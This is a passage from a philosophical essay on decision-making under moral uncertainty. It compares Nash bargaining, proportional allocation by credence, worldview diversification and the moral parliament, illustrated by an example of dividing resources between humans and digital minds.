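where each exponent is the credence in that theory. This rule is the asymmetric Nash solution. The mathematician John Nash proposed the original version in 1950, with equal exponents for all bargainers.

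Multiplying gains favours deals that spread them evenly. If two theories have equal credence, an option with a gain of 4 on each beats an option with gains of 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 is 16 and 2 × 6 is 12. Adding the gains would give a tie. The exponents give more weight to more credible theories. They also solve My Favourite Theory's counting problem, at least for exact copies. Listing a theory twice, with half the credence each time, leaves the product unchanged, because *x*<sup>0.45</sup> × *x*<sup>0.45</sup> = *x*<sup>0.9</sup>.

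Nash showed that his version of the bargaining rule is the only one that meets four conditions. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) sets them out. Rescaling one bargainer's values must not change the deal. No other available deal may be better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that was not chosen must not change the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version drops the equal-treatment condition because credences in moral theories are usually unequal.

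The model covers only theories that handle ordinary risk by maximizing expected value. This excludes theories with cyclic rankings and theories that judge a gamble by its worst possible result. Each theory must also assign bounded values to the available options, so the model cannot handle a theory that treats one of them, such as telling a lie, as infinitely wrong.

### Why the stakes ratio drops out

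Multiplying every impartialist value by *K* makes every impartialist gain *K* times larger. With a credence of 0.1 in impartialism, this makes the Nash product of every division *K*<sup>0.1</sup> times larger, or about 4 times larger if *K* is a million, so the best division stays the best. Adding a constant to all of a theory's values doesn't change the best division either, because the constant cancels when one subtracts the value of disagreement.

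Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which option wins. The decision-maker maximizes

*p*<sub>1</sub> log *g*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + *p*<sub>2</sub> log *g*<sub>2</sub>(*A*) + … + *p*<sub>n</sub> log *g*<sub>n</sub>(*A*).

Nash bargaining is MEC with the logarithm of each theory's gain in place of its choiceworthiness. Doubling a gain adds the same amount to its logarithm whether the gain starts at 1% or 50% of what is possible. A loss of a given size therefore lowers the logarithm much more when the gain is already small, and the logarithm falls to minus infinity as the gain approaches zero. If disagreement is the worst outcome on every theory, and some division is better than disagreement on all of them, no theory with a positive credence ends up with zero gain.

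The Nash solution does not depend on *K*, which is an advantage only if nobody knows what *K* is. When two theories share a unit of value, as a person-affecting view and impartialism plausibly do, there may be decent evidence that one has 125 times as much at stake. The Nash solution does not use that evidence, and Sepielli's objection to treating theories like voters applies to it as much as to normalization.

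### The worked case

One candidate for the disagreement point combines the worst available outcomes on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it the anti-utopia point. It need not be a possible outcome, since humans and digital minds could not both lose everything to each other. In the worked case both theories have a value of 0 there, so with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 the decision-maker maximizes

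*v*(*h*)<sup>0.9</sup> × (1 − *h*)<sup>0.1</sup>.

With linear values, *v*(*h*) = *h* and the maximum is at a human share of 90%. On the saturating curve, the best human share satisfies *h*² + 10*kh* = 9*k*, which gives 0.99%. Digital minds then receive about 99% of the resources, and humans still have about 99.9% of the value possible on the human-favouring theory. These shares, like the others below, are illustrative calculations.

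| Credence in the human-favouring theory | Human share, linear | Human share, saturating | Human-favouring value of the saturating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.33% | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.11% | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.900 |

The last row is almost exactly Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, so someone 99.9% sure of impartialism should choose that policy if the saturating curve is right. Under MEC, the same person would choose it only at one value of *K*.

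Policy C does even better when the only options are A, B, C and lotteries between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example, in which each of two theories scores its favourite option at 1, the other theory's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. The compromise is the Nash solution whenever the credence in either theory is between 30% and 70%. C scores 0.9 on the human-favouring theory and 0.9999 on the other, so it is the Nash solution over a wider range, whenever the credence in the human-favouring theory is between about 0.01% and 90%.

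The 1% share depends on how the 0.9 credence in human-favouring views is divided. Suppose 0.8 goes to a person-affecting view with saturating values and 0.1 to a strict property view with linear ones. The human share then rises from 1% to 50%. Once humans have a few percent, there is almost nothing more to gain on the person-affecting view, so it barely affects the rest of the bargain. The division then depends mainly on the property view and impartialism, which have equal credences. A decision-maker who wants to use these figures would need to know how their own credence in human-favouring views divides between the person-affecting view and the property view.

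### What happens without a deal

If employers and a union fail to agree, the result is a strike, and both sides know roughly what it would cost. Moral theories in one person's head have no equivalent of a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit this, and propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the procedure give satisfactory answers. Besides anti-utopia, they suggest a "random dictator", a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the credence in it, or some independently specified outcome, such as doing nothing.

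In the worked case, the random dictator gives humans everything with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, so disagreement is worth 0.9 on the human-favouring theory and 0.1 on the impartialist one. The table compares this with other possibilities.

| Without a deal | Human-favouring value | Impartialist value | Human share, linear | Human share, saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome on each theory | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1.0% |
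| Random dictator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 3.0% |
| Humans keep 0.01%, nobody uses the rest | 0.0001 (linear) or 0.9 (saturating) | 0 | 90% | 3.1% |
| Humans keep everything | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Catastrophe for humans | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

With linear values and a random dictator, bargaining can't benefit both sides, because any division other than 90% for humans leaves one side worse off than the lottery would. On the saturating curve, both sides can gain a great deal from bargaining. The lottery carries a one in ten chance of ruin for humans and a nine in ten chance that digital minds get nothing, so both sides prefer a division that gives humans a few percent.

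The human share is higher than with the worst-outcome point because the human-favouring theory already has 0.9 without a deal. Measured from 0.9, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the theory's gain by a tenth, compared with less than 1% when measured from 0. Credences also count twice, once in the lottery and again in the exponents. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original version, in which the exponents are equal and credences affect only the disagreement point. In that version, with a random dictator, the saturating share returns to 1.0%.

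A defender of existing property would probably choose the "humans keep everything" row. If humans own all the resources and keep them when no deal is reached, any transfer makes them slightly worse off on the human-favouring theory, so no deal is possible. This holds even on the saturating curve, where humans would lose about a ten-thousandth of the total value by giving up 90% of resources. If most of the resources to be divided are unclaimed in space, the third row seems closer to the truth, and the human share in that row is about the same as under the random dictator.

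The decision-maker therefore still has to pick a number that neither theory supplies, even though *K* is gone. Kaczmarek and colleagues object that this number is a free variable in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model. They propose tying it to ownership by giving each theory's representative control of resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory.

### How an improbable theory can still take everything

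The last row of the table has humans losing everything to a theory with a credence of 0.1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition for this kind of result when there are two options and lotteries between them. Let *a* be the favourite on the more credible theory, theory 1, and *b* the favourite on theory 2. The Nash solution is *b*, with certainty, if

*p*<sub>2</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub> > [*c*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*b*)] / [*c*<sub>1</sub>(*b*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*D*)] × [*c*<sub>2</sub>(*b*) − *c*<sub>2</sub>(*D*)] / [*c*<sub>2</sub>(*b*) − *c*<sub>2</sub>(*a*)].

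The first fraction is small when disagreement is far worse according to theory 1 than letting theory 2 have its way. The second is close to 1 when disagreement is about as bad according to theory 2 as letting theory 1 have its way. Both conditions hold when disagreement would be a disaster according to theory 1, the credible theory, but only disappointing according to theory 2. Theory 1 is then in a very weak bargaining position.

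With linear values, the same condition covers any division of resources, because both theories value a 30% share the same as a 30% chance of everything. Suppose that on the human-favouring theory, getting everything scores 1, getting nothing scores 0, and failure to agree scores −10. On the impartialist theory, failure to agree scores 0. The right-hand side is 1/10 × 1, or 0.1. The ratio of credences is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which exceeds 0.1, so the condition holds and digital minds get everything.

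The human share falls to zero gradually. If disagreement scores −*x* on the human-favouring theory, the human share is 0.9 − 0.1*x*, so it is 80% when *x* is 1, 40% when *x* is 5 and zero when *x* is 9 or more. The share rises to 100% much more quickly when disagreement is bad on the impartialist theory instead. If disagreement would fill the world with suffering digital minds, and this is at least a ninth as far below zero on that theory as total victory is above it, humans get everything.

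Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it unclear whether the condition ever holds in real cases where fanaticism is a worry. A careless choice of anti-utopia point can satisfy it by accident. If the available options include an atrocity against humans that scores −10 on the human-favouring theory and 0 on the impartialist one, then the worst outcome for humans is −10, and they lose their whole share merely because an act nobody would choose is possible. The remedy, as in the grant-making example, is to take the worst outcomes from the Pareto frontier only.

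Diminishing returns protect humans more here than the choice of disagreement point does. On the saturating curve, with disagreement at −10, humans still get 0.3% of resources and over 99% of what the human-favouring theory values. They would get nothing only if disagreement scored about −810,000 or lower. That figure matches the value of *K* at which the human share vanishes under MEC, because the curve's steep initial slope has to be outweighed in both calculations.

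The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a rival to Nash's that replaces his condition about removing options with one about improving them. It selects the best deal in which every bargainer gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Like Nash's solution, it is unaffected by rescaling, so *K* drops out. In the catastrophe case with linear values, it gives humans 8.3% instead of nothing, because it depends on the fraction of the possible gain and not on how bad a breakdown would be for any bargainer. But its standard form has no exponents for credences. Starting from the worst outcome on each theory, it gives humans 50% with linear values and 0.33% on the saturating curve, whether the human-favouring theory has a credence of 0.9 or 0.001. Starting from a random dictator makes credences matter again, and the shares are then 90% and 1.0%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave this rule for others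 to investigate.

### Splitting the pot or tossing a coin

One attraction of the Nash solution is that it can justify compromise where MEC can't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can spend a fixed charitable budget on poverty or animal welfare but is unsure how much animal suffering counts. On one theory he takes seriously, money spent on poverty does vastly more good, and on another the opposite is true. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each extra pound does as much good as the last, James should spend it all on one cause under MEC, unless the two are exactly tied. Under the Nash solution, measured from the worst outcome on each theory, he should split it in line with his credences.

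A drawback of Nash bargaining is that it ranks splitting the budget no higher than tossing a weighted coin and spending the whole budget on the winner. The solution depends only on expected value according to each theory, and when value is linear in money, a 70% share of the budget has the same expected value as a 70% chance of all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the budget would be equally content with the coin toss.

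With linear values, the worked case has the same feature at much higher stakes. Giving humans 90% of resources scores 0.9<sup>0.9</sup> × 0.1<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 0.72. A lottery that gives them everything with 90% probability and nothing otherwise gets the same score. One could defend choosing a charity by coin toss because, if thousands of donors did so, the total would be divided roughly in proportion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this brings in the separate problem of how to coordinate many people. The defence also doesn't apply to a division that happens only once.

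A lottery in which humans could lose everything seems monstrous. If that is because losing everything is far worse than keeping everything is good, then human-favouring value isn't linear. On the saturating curve, the lottery scores 0.72, whereas giving humans 1% for certain scores 0.998. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar argument about James. Either the good his money does has diminishing returns, in which case MEC can also recommend splitting it, or splitting it isn't better, even if it feels natural.

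This problem arises because the Nash solution is risk-averse about which theory is true but risk-neutral about everything else. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two theories are equally credible, and a coin toss decides what an action leads to. If the coin lands heads, the first action has a value of 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. If it lands tails, these values are reversed. The second action has a value of 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second however the coin lands. Both actions offer a 50% chance of 2 and a 50% chance of 1 overall, so MEC ranks them equally. But with a disagreement point of zero, the Nash product is 1.5 for the first action and about 1.41 for the second, because the first has an expected value of 1.5 on both theories.

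Nash bargaining does not protect humans' share of resources when the uncertainty is about whether digital minds are sentient. With linear values, a 0.1 credence in a moral theory on which digital welfare counts leaves humans 90% of resources under the Nash solution. If the 0.1 credence is instead in the factual claim that digital minds feel anything, there is no competing moral theory to balance impartialism in the bargain, and humans can get nothing.

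### Choices that do not fit together

The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are mixed with a third prospect in the same proportions. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Measured from the worst-outcome point, giving everything to humans scores zero because the impartialist gain is zero, and giving everything to digital minds also scores zero. By independence, a lottery between these two options should be no better than giving everything to humans, but the lottery scores up to 0.72.

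Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat this as an objection in itself, since any procedure that truly differs from MEC must break one of the axioms. Hänni and Popper (2023) are more critical in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, which relies on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the decision-maker and each theory satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the decision-maker never goes against a unanimous preference of the theories. Then all the decision-maker's choices must maximize a weighted sum of the theories' values with fixed weights.

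Any single Nash choice passes this test because some set of weights would have produced it, but those weights change from one choice to the next. In the linear version of the worked case, a 90% human share is consistent with MEC only if *K* is 9, the value at which every division ties. On the saturating curve, the 1% share implies a *K* of about 1. Hänni and Popper give an example with two theories and two decisions. In the first decision, each theory's top-ranked option is worth 1 on that theory and 0 on the other. The second decision is the same, except that the first theory's top-ranked option is worth 2 on that theory. The Nash solution is an even lottery in both decisions. In the first decision, this implies equal weights. In the second, it implies that the second theory has twice the weight of the first.

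If values add up across the two decisions, this inconsistency leaves the decision-maker with a pair of choices that is worse on both theories than another available pair. Applying the Nash solution to each decision separately gives two even lotteries, which are worth 1.5 in total on the first theory and 1 on the second. The decision-maker could instead follow the second theory in the first decision and, in the second decision, follow the first theory with 80% probability and the second theory otherwise. The totals would then be 1.6 and 1.2.

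### Small worlds and large ones

The obvious response is to make the decisions together. An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how much this can matter. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also donate $1 million to either reducing extinction risk or supporting local homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and where the money goes matters a great deal. Under common-sense morality, supporting the homeless is slightly better, but killing is far worse than letting die.

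| Plan | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions one at a time, each has two options, and two equally credible theories disagree about which is better. The Nash solution, measured from the worst outcome on each theory, is to toss one fair coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide what to do with the money. This has an expected value of 0 on both theories and a 50% chance that she kills someone. If she considers all four plans at once, she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. Each theory then gets its preferred option in the decision where it has more at stake by its own standards. The Nash solution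 can therefore respond to stakes without comparing them across theories, but only if she considers the decisions together.

The division of resources with digital minds can likewise depend on whether Earth and space are bargained over separately or together. Suppose Earth has 5% of all resources and space has 95%. On the impartialist theory, a unit of resources is worth the same anywhere. On the human-favouring theory, 95% of the value depends on humans' share of Earth and 5% on their share of space, and value is linear in each share. At the usual credences, separate bargains give humans 90% of both Earth and space, while a joint bargain gives them all of Earth and nothing in space. Moving from separate bargains to a joint one raises the value from 0.9 to 0.95 on the human-favouring theory and from 0.1 to 0.95 on the impartialist one, but cuts the human share of all resources from 90% to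 5%. The numbers are invented, but the changes would go in the same direction for any decision-maker who thinks humans have a stronger claim to Earth than to distant galaxies.

In principle, the right bundle includes every decision a person will ever make. Nobody can work with a bundle that size, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that any smaller one is arbitrary. They call this the problem of small worlds. MEC avoids it when the theories treat the issues as separate, because expected choiceworthiness then adds up across decisions.

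Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a smaller bundle need not be arbitrary. A theory of what to do under uncertainty is meant for someone making a decision, so the options should be the plans that person can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle on any of the four plans in the table, so she should compare all four. No human can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so nobody has to consider one. This approach gives Jenny sensible advice, but it makes the human share depend on how far ahead the decision-maker can plan. In the Earth and space example, a government would leave humans no part of space if it could decide both questions at once, but 90% of it if it could only decide them in turn.

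MEC also has less of an advantage over Nash bargaining than it seems to. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that MEC with normalized values can have a small-worlds problem too. Under narrow normalization, both of Jenny's separate choices are ties. Only MEC with a fixed scale, such as the one broad normalization provides, has the advantage.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have become less sure which approach is better. In the 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, citing small worlds and the indifference to coin tosses. They thought the most plausible reason to disagree was bargaining's greater resistance to fanaticism. In the abstract of their 2024 article, they call it an open question whether bargaining or MEC with normalized values is superior.

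## Dividing resources in proportion to credence

A simpler compromise is to give each theory a share of resources equal to one's credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this rule Proportionality. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money to match her credences, so a credence of 0.6 in the first theory sends 60% to deworming. In the worked case, Proportionality gives humans 90% of resources, whatever the value of *K*.

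Under MEC, Jane would almost never split the money, for the same reason that James should spend his whole charitable budget on one cause if each extra pound does as much good as the last.

### Theories as property owners

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* derives the proportional split from an imaginary market. If Jane had unlimited money, she could fund both charities and her uncertainty would not matter. Her problem is partly scarcity, which societies often handle by assigning property and letting owners trade.

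The decision-maker first imagines a representative for each moral theory and gives each representative a share of every resource equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The shares include money, working hours and any debts. Each representative is certain that its own theory is true but has the same evidence as the decision-maker about everything else.

A representative can then use its share in any way the decision-maker could. Jane's two representatives have nothing to gain from each other, so each funds its favourite charity. Jane should do what the two representatives do combined.

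In other cases the representatives do better by trading. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who has to choose both a career and where to donate. One of her theories says it is most important that she do climate research, and the other that she donate to global health. The first theory's representative can buy working hours from the second's and pay with its money and wages. Kathleen then spends more of her time on climate research than her credence in the first theory alone would suggest, and gives all her money to global health.

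Representatives can also trade over time. In another of Lloyd's examples, the representatives of two equally credible theories divide 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later. One theory's best opportunity comes now and the other's comes later. If each representative spends half the resource on each occasion, the outcome is worth 750 according to each theory. Letting one representative control everything now and the other control everything later raises that value to 1,100 for each.

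Usually many deals would benefit both sides, so the model needs a rule for choosing one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule, but Lloyd prefers one called Position Maximin, which considers only efficient deals that leave neither side worse off than no deal would. It scores each deal for each side by the fraction of those deals that are no better for that side, then picks the deal whose lower score is highest. When two sides bargain over an amount of one resource, the rule picks the midpoint of the range both would accept. Unlike Nash's rule, it also works for theories that do not treat risk in the standard way.

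Proportional ownership gives very different results from the versions of Nash bargaining that start from a lottery or from each theory's worst outcome. Lloyd considers a theory on which the value of health spending rises with the square root of the money, and gives it a credence of 0.6. If the alternative to a deal is a lottery over which theory decides, the Nash solution gives health only about half the budget, because the theory's representative will accept less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why that should shrink a theory's share. The same mechanism produced the 3% human share on the saturating curve. Under proportional ownership, a representative who already owns 90% of the resources doesn't face that risk, so they don't need to accept so little.

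### Small credences and enormous stakes

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes a similar approach less formally and calls it internal bargaining. One example is a donor with almost no credence in a religion on which saving a soul is incomparably more valuable than saving a life. Under MEC, the donor should pay for conversions instead of malaria prevention, but under internal bargaining, this tiny credence controls only a tiny part of the donation. Likewise, someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's demanding view of what rich people owe the poor gives away roughly 10% of their resources.

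Proportional division protects strongly against fanaticism. If *K* is a trillion and the credence in impartialism is one in ten million, digital minds get a ten-millionth of the resources under proportional division, whereas they get everything under MEC, even on the saturating curve.

Plant defends treating moral uncertainty differently from ordinary risk by comparing two gambles. Most people could accept passing up the certainty of saving one life for a one in a million chance of saving a billion. But it seems a mistake to make the same sacrifice to convert someone to a religion that has a one in a million chance of being true, even if a conversion would then be worth a billion lives. Plant explains the difference by saying that the first prize certainly has value, whereas the second probably has none. The intuition is real, but this may not be the right explanation, since someone who loses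 the first gamble also achieves nothing. Lloyd offers another difference. Someone who bets on dice many times can expect the wins and losses to average out, but a moral theory that is wrong about one decision will be wrong about every similar one.

The drawback of this protection is that it ignores stakes even when they are known. Lloyd concedes that replacing a theory with a version whose stakes are a hundred times higher would change nothing, and responds by denying that stakes can be compared across theories. On this view, someone who says that killing animals is much worse if they have rights means that its wrongness is a larger multiple of some benchmark, such as the wrongness of killing a human. Each multiple is measured within a single theory.

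Lloyd's reading explains how people can talk about the size of a wrong without a common scale. But it relies on a benchmark within each theory, and people who use killing a human as the benchmark generally assume that it is about equally bad under both theories. Lloyd rejects that assumption and argues that each human may matter more under a utilitarianism that counts only humans than under one that also counts animals. Anyone who finds this argument unconvincing has a reason to think that proportional division ignores something important.

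### A safe option that is nobody's favourite

The best-known objection uses a type of case named after the philosopher Frank Jackson. Suppose a flood threatens 100 miners who are all in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. If you block the shaft they are in, they all survive, but if you block the other one, they all drown. If you block neither, ten die. You should block neither, even though you know that blocking one of the shafts would be better.

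Lloyd gives a moral version with these values:

| Option | First theory (credence 0.51) | Second theory (credence 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| First theory's favourite | 10 | −10 |
| Safe option | 9 | 9 |
| Second theory's favourite | −10 | 10 |

The safe option looks clearly right, but a simple proportional rule would never put any resources into it, because it isn't the best option on either theory. Suppose the theories are equally credible and the options are three ways of spending 100 units of money. Spending all 100 units on the safe option is worth 900 on both theories. Spending 50 units on each theory's best option is worth 0 on both, because the two halves cancel out.

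Lloyd and Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the representatives would see this and sign a contract to fund the safe option. They extend this answer to choices that cannot be split, starting from the random dictator lottery. In the table, the lottery has an expected value of 0.2 on the first theory and −0.2 on the second. Both representatives prefer the safe option, which is worth 9, so they agree in advance to choose it whoever wins the lottery.

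This answers the objection as stated, but the answer comes from the contract, and the proportional shares only set the starting position. The contract depends on neither side owning too much. Plant notes that a representative with £1,000 may refuse to compromise with one who has £1. Suppose, for illustration, that the credence in the first theory is 0.96 and there are again 100 units to spend. Without a deal, the first representative gets 920, which is more than the 900 from spending everything on the safe option. Under either Nash's rule or Lloyd's, the two representatives would put about 58 units into the first theory's favourite and 42 into the safe option. That split is worth about −200 on the second theory.

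If the values in the table are on a common scale, that result is not obviously wrong, since MEC would put all 100 units into the option that is best on the first theory. But if the second theory's stakes were 100 times larger, MEC would put all 100 units into the safe option, while the bargain would stay the same. This is because the contracts reflect how much each option matters by a theory's own standards, but not how much is at stake on one theory compared with another.

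Some choices also leave nothing to bargain over. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. You have a credence of 0.1 in a theory that tells you to push him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. Under the lottery, you have a 10% chance of killing George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which you do whatever the lottery is most likely to select. This version spares George, but when no contract is possible, it amounts to choosing the option most likely to be right, regardless of the stakes.

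### The worked case

With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the human-favouring representative owns 90% of the resources at any value of *K*. If this division is the only decision, any change makes one side worse off, so the representatives don't trade. Humans get 90% whether values are linear or follow the saturating curve.

On the saturating curve, nearly all of the 90% human share is wasted. Cutting it to 1% would lower the human-favouring value by about 0.0011 and raise the impartialist value from 0.1 to 0.99. Even if *K* is 1, the expected gain from the cut is about 90 times the expected loss. If *K* is 125, as in the earlier estimate based on a shared unit of human welfare, the expected gain is about 11,000 times the expected loss.

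The human-favouring representative should therefore be willing to trade away most of its share for very little. Suppose the decision-maker also controls a smaller budget that could restore Earth's historic cities. The impartialist representative owns a tenth of this budget, which is worth 0.005 on the human-favouring scale and 0.001 on the impartialist one. The table shows the human share of the main stock if the two representatives can trade. These figures, like the others for the worked case, are illustrative.

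| | Human share, linear | Human share, saturating | Human-favouring value of the saturating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90% | 90% | 0.999999 |
| Trade at Lloyd's price | 89.7% | 45% | 0.99999 |
| Trade at Nash's price | 89.7% | 4.5% | 0.9998 |

On the saturating curve, the human-favouring representative would accept any share above about 0.22% in exchange for that tenth of the smaller budget. Lloyd's rule ranks deals by the amount of resources that changes hands, so it sets the human share at the midpoint between 0.22% and 89.9%. That is about 45%, far more than humans can use. Nash's rule is based on gains in value, and it sets the share at 4.5% because the human-favouring representative loses very little value by going that low. The human share is therefore ten times larger under Lloyd's rule, which he adopts only tentatively.

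The impartialist representative could also offer its tenth of Earth. In the earlier example, 95% of resources were in space, but 95% of human-favouring value depended on Earth. If the representatives start with proportional shares of both and trade at Nash's exchange rate, humans end up with all of Earth and nothing in space, which is 5% of all resources and the same result as the joint Nash bargain.

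If the impartialist representative has nothing the other side wants, the waste remains. This could easily happen when most of the resources humanity will ever control are being divided, because little else is left to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a related case in which George must choose between buying a dream car and making a donation that would save a child. His common-sense theory permits either, so its representative has no reason to refuse the donation or to ask for anything in return. They conclude that George may do either with that theory's share of the money. Similarly, if a human-favouring theory were completely indifferent to anything above 1%, the decision-maker could give the surplus to digital minds but would not have to. On the saturating curve, the theory is not quite indifferent, so its representative keeps the surplus.

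Promises of later payment are risky for humans. Lloyd holds that a person's current credences should determine what the contracts require, so that nobody is bound by a theory they have given up. Suppose the human-favouring representative hands over resources now in return for influence later. If the decision-maker then loses confidence in the representative's theory, that influence shrinks, and by then the resources may already be running digital minds.

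Suppose instead that the only options are policies A, B and C, and that the saturating curve is right. The human-favouring theory values the random dictator lottery at 0.9, the same as policy C, so its representative gains nothing by agreeing to C for certain. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the two representatives would settle on a lottery with a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C. Anyone who follows the second version of the rule, which is to do whatever is most likely in the lottery, should choose C.

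### Worldview diversification

Some philanthropists already divide money in roughly this way. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, has helped Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It calls its approach worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, including beliefs about facts and strategy as well as moral views.

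Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews. One emphasizes measurable improvements in human health and well-being, another the prevention of global catastrophes, and a third scientific and technological progress. The fourth extends moral concern to animals. The organization generally bases each worldview's share of resources on how credible it seems overall, rather than comparing them all on a single metric. It accepts that this will not maximize impact by any one standard. Its main reason is that there may be no neutral scale on which to compare the worldviews.

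This resembles Proportionality but is looser. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula and might act differently if one worldview came to seem overwhelmingly better. When it introduced the term in 2016, it said that diversifying did not mean dividing resources evenly. Some of its reasons for diversifying would also apply to someone certain of one moral theory. For example, the best opportunities in any field run out, and an organization that works in several fields can change direction more easily. It also thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

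Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that if the practice is meant to approximate maximizing expected value, it does so poorly. A funder with that aim should estimate the relative value of projects in different areas and move money until the last dollar does equal good in each area and each year. This criticism applies to a funder who believes such estimates are possible, but Coefficient Giving's main argument is that for some worldviews they are not. On the saturating curve, however, the 90% human share looks wasteful even without an exact exchange rate, because only a *K* of about 0.01 or less would justify keeping most of the surplus from digital minds.

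### Where one worldview ends and another begins

Proportional shares avoid the counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory. If someone splits a human-favouring theory with a credence of 0.9 into nine copies with 0.1 each, the copies are still allotted 90% of the resources in total. But the split can change the terms of trade, because Kaczmarek and colleagues give every representative equal weight, so nine copies count nine times. In the example with the smaller budget, this raises the human share on the saturating curve from 4.5% to 12.5%. Weighting each representative by credence would give 12.5% however many copies there are. Copies also don't affect Lloyd's pricing rule, which depends only on the least satisfied representative.

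It is also unclear whether a worldview can include factual beliefs. In Lloyd's model, as in Nash bargaining, humans can get nothing if the decision-maker is a utilitarian whose only doubt is whether digital minds feel anything. But if the belief that digital minds feel things belongs to a separate worldview, as Coefficient Giving's broader definition might allow, then a credence of 0.1 in that worldview gives it 10% of the resources and leaves 90% for humans.

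Combining different theories into one worldview can also bring swamping back. Coefficient Giving tries to put different outcomes on a common scale within its global health and well-being work, but not between worldviews. Suppose a decision-maker has a credence of 0.5 in a strict property view, 0.4 in a person-affecting view with saturating values, and 0.1 in impartialism. If each theory controls its own share and there is no trade, humans get 90%. If the decision-maker instead treats the last two as a single welfare-based worldview, that worldview controls half the resources, and the decision-maker uses MEC to allocate them. The property view's half already gives humans almost everything the person-affecting view values, so even at a *K* of 1, MEC gives all of the other half to digital minds. The human share falls from 90% to 50%, although no credence has changed.

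## The moral parliament

A moral parliament gives each theory a share of the votes on a single decision, whereas proportionality gives each theory's representative a share of the resources. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about joint work with Ord. The decision-maker imagines that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the decision-maker does whatever the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

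Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out a fuller version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They favour a rule called proportional chances voting, under which each delegate casts one ballot and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. Proportional chances voting gives even ten delegates a 10% chance of getting the option they vote for, so the majority has a reason to offer them something they can accept.

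A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent with a credence of 0.1% in an anti-technology theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent holds a lottery at every step, it will almost certainly do this eventually. Bostrom's solution, which Newberry and Ord keep, is to have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they never find out.

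Newberry and Ord apply the model to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts vertebrates, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in one that forbids eating pork. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because 60 of its 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the linguine and none strongly oppose the curry. They are judging how the delegates would negotiate, since the example gives no values from which to calculate a result.

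### Ninety delegates against ten

In the worked case, a parliament of 100 delegates has 90 for the human-favouring theory and 10 for the impartialist one. If the delegates make no deal, they expect the random dictator lottery to decide the outcome, with a 90% chance that humans get everything and a 10% chance that digital minds do.

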